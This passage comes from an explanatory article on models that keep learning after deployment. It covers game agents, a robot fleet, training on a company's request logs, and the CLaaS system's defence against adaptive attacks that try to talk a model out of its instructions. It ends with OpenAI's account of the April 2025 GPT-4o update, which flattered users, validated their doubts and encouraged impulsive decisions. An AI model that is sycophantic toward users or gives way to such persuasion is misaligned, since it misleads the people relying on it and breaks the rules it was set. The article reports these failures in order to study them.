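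4. The updated model plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

On the box game, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of the puzzles with no experience. Training on raw records of play left it at 7.8%, while training with notes raised it to 21.4%, so most of the gain came from summarising the records. In the other game, a smaller model reached 31.1% with notes from its own games and 22.7% with notes from a larger model's games, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Its score on a separate instruction-following test stayed close to the original, but fell when the model trained on answers written by the copy with the notes. The games are tiny, and most puzzles remained unsolved.

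*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) stores the model's conversations in a replay memory. It was tested on 100 scenarios in which another model tried to talk an 8-billion-parameter model into breaking its instructions, adapting its attacks as the defender improved. A program checked whether each reply followed the rules. Training drew random batches from the memory and updated a LoRA add-on while the conversations continued. The best version ended with a defence success rate of 75.2%, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. Putting past examples in the prompt instead of training on them gave a rate of 24.1% and more forgetting.

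The memory evicts the oldest conversations when it is full. It also evicts any conversation after a set number of training updates, because the training method learns from the model's own choices and a conversation becomes less useful as the model moves away from the version that produced it. Earlier eviction rules didn't need to account for this. With one training algorithm, results improved as the limit rose to 25 updates, then became unstable at 50, though the best algorithm tolerated 50.

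AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) is a write-up of a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of the startup Trajectory, which trains a model to match a copy of itself that has extra information. Malde reports that on longer tasks, of 50 to 100 steps, with models of about 120 billion parameters, the copy kept diverging from the route the model had taken, and the model learned to hesitate, using words like "wait" and "but" more and more. The extra information can also give away the answer, which teaches the model to skip the investigation. Trajectory therefore rewrites this information as less direct hints. If a login failed because a token had expired, for example, the rewritten hint only suggests checking the logs. Malde calls the present stage pseudo-continual learning because the data arrives through use but the updates still happen in offline batches.

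*Learning on the Job* (2026) lets agents learn from feedback on their work while the model's weights stay frozen. The model therefore can't forget in the sense used in continual learning, though the *CLaaS* result shows that examples in a prompt don't always help.

### A fleet of robots

Physical results, such as whether a drink ends up in the glass, give robots feedback from outside the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea. In four hours, the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. A shared memory held successes, failures and the moments when a person took over. A central computer trained the model on this memory and older data, and sent the updated model to every robot after each 50 training steps.

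AGIBOT Finch's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account, explains why the system doesn't filter its experience for good demonstrations. A robot that learns by imitation has to discard failures, because it would copy them. This system instead learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to success, so a failed attempt is useful evidence. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the long tasks earn partial credit for each step:

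| Training | Average, all eight tasks | Average, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Imitation of successful attempts, with human corrections (HG-DAgger) | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| The new method, older data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The new method, with the fleet's experience | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ mainly in the new data. The fleet's experience added 12 points on the long tasks, where small early mistakes often cause failures minutes later. HG-DAgger differs in the learning method as well as the data. The system doesn't model safety explicitly, which limits where robots could learn this way. A follow-up, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), uses up to 96 robots and no expert corrections to measure how performance changes with fleet size.

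### Training on request logs

An office assistant seldom gets such clear feedback. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model at the Russian company T-Tech that answers 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications.

Many of the requests come from templates, with only a name or number changed, so a random sample contains many near-copies. The researchers mask the parts that vary, group similar requests, and give each group a share of the sample proportional to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of 100 times as many. This rule corresponds to $\rho = 0.5$, halfway between sampling groups in proportion to their size and sampling them equally. Requests in the resulting sample differed from each other much more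 than those in a random sample (an average distance of 0.95 against 0.65), and the sample stayed closer to the real traffic than one chosen for variety alone.

The training data includes the logged requests but not the logged answers. A model with about seven times as many parameters writes new answers, so the assistant doesn't train on its own output. The logs make up 20% of the data for general skills, and the rest comes from a public collection. Including the logs improved results only a little. On a test built from the company's own traffic, the original model scored 59.5, the model trained without internal data 66.8, and the model trained with it 69.6. On the other tests, the two trained models scored about the same.

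The final stage of training used a reward model, a program that scores answers as a person would. Adding T-Tech's own comparisons between answers to the reward model's training data lowered the assistant's score from 70.7 to 68.6 and lengthened its average answer from 286 tokens to 362. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial preferences about style.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

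OpenAI had a more public failure of this kind on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

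OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't reveal sycophancy, because the reward measures much the same thing. Ratings are also incomplete, like the lender's records. They come only from users who choose to give them, some of whom may be trying to manipulate the model, and a user who took bad advice may not find out until long after giving a thumbs-up.
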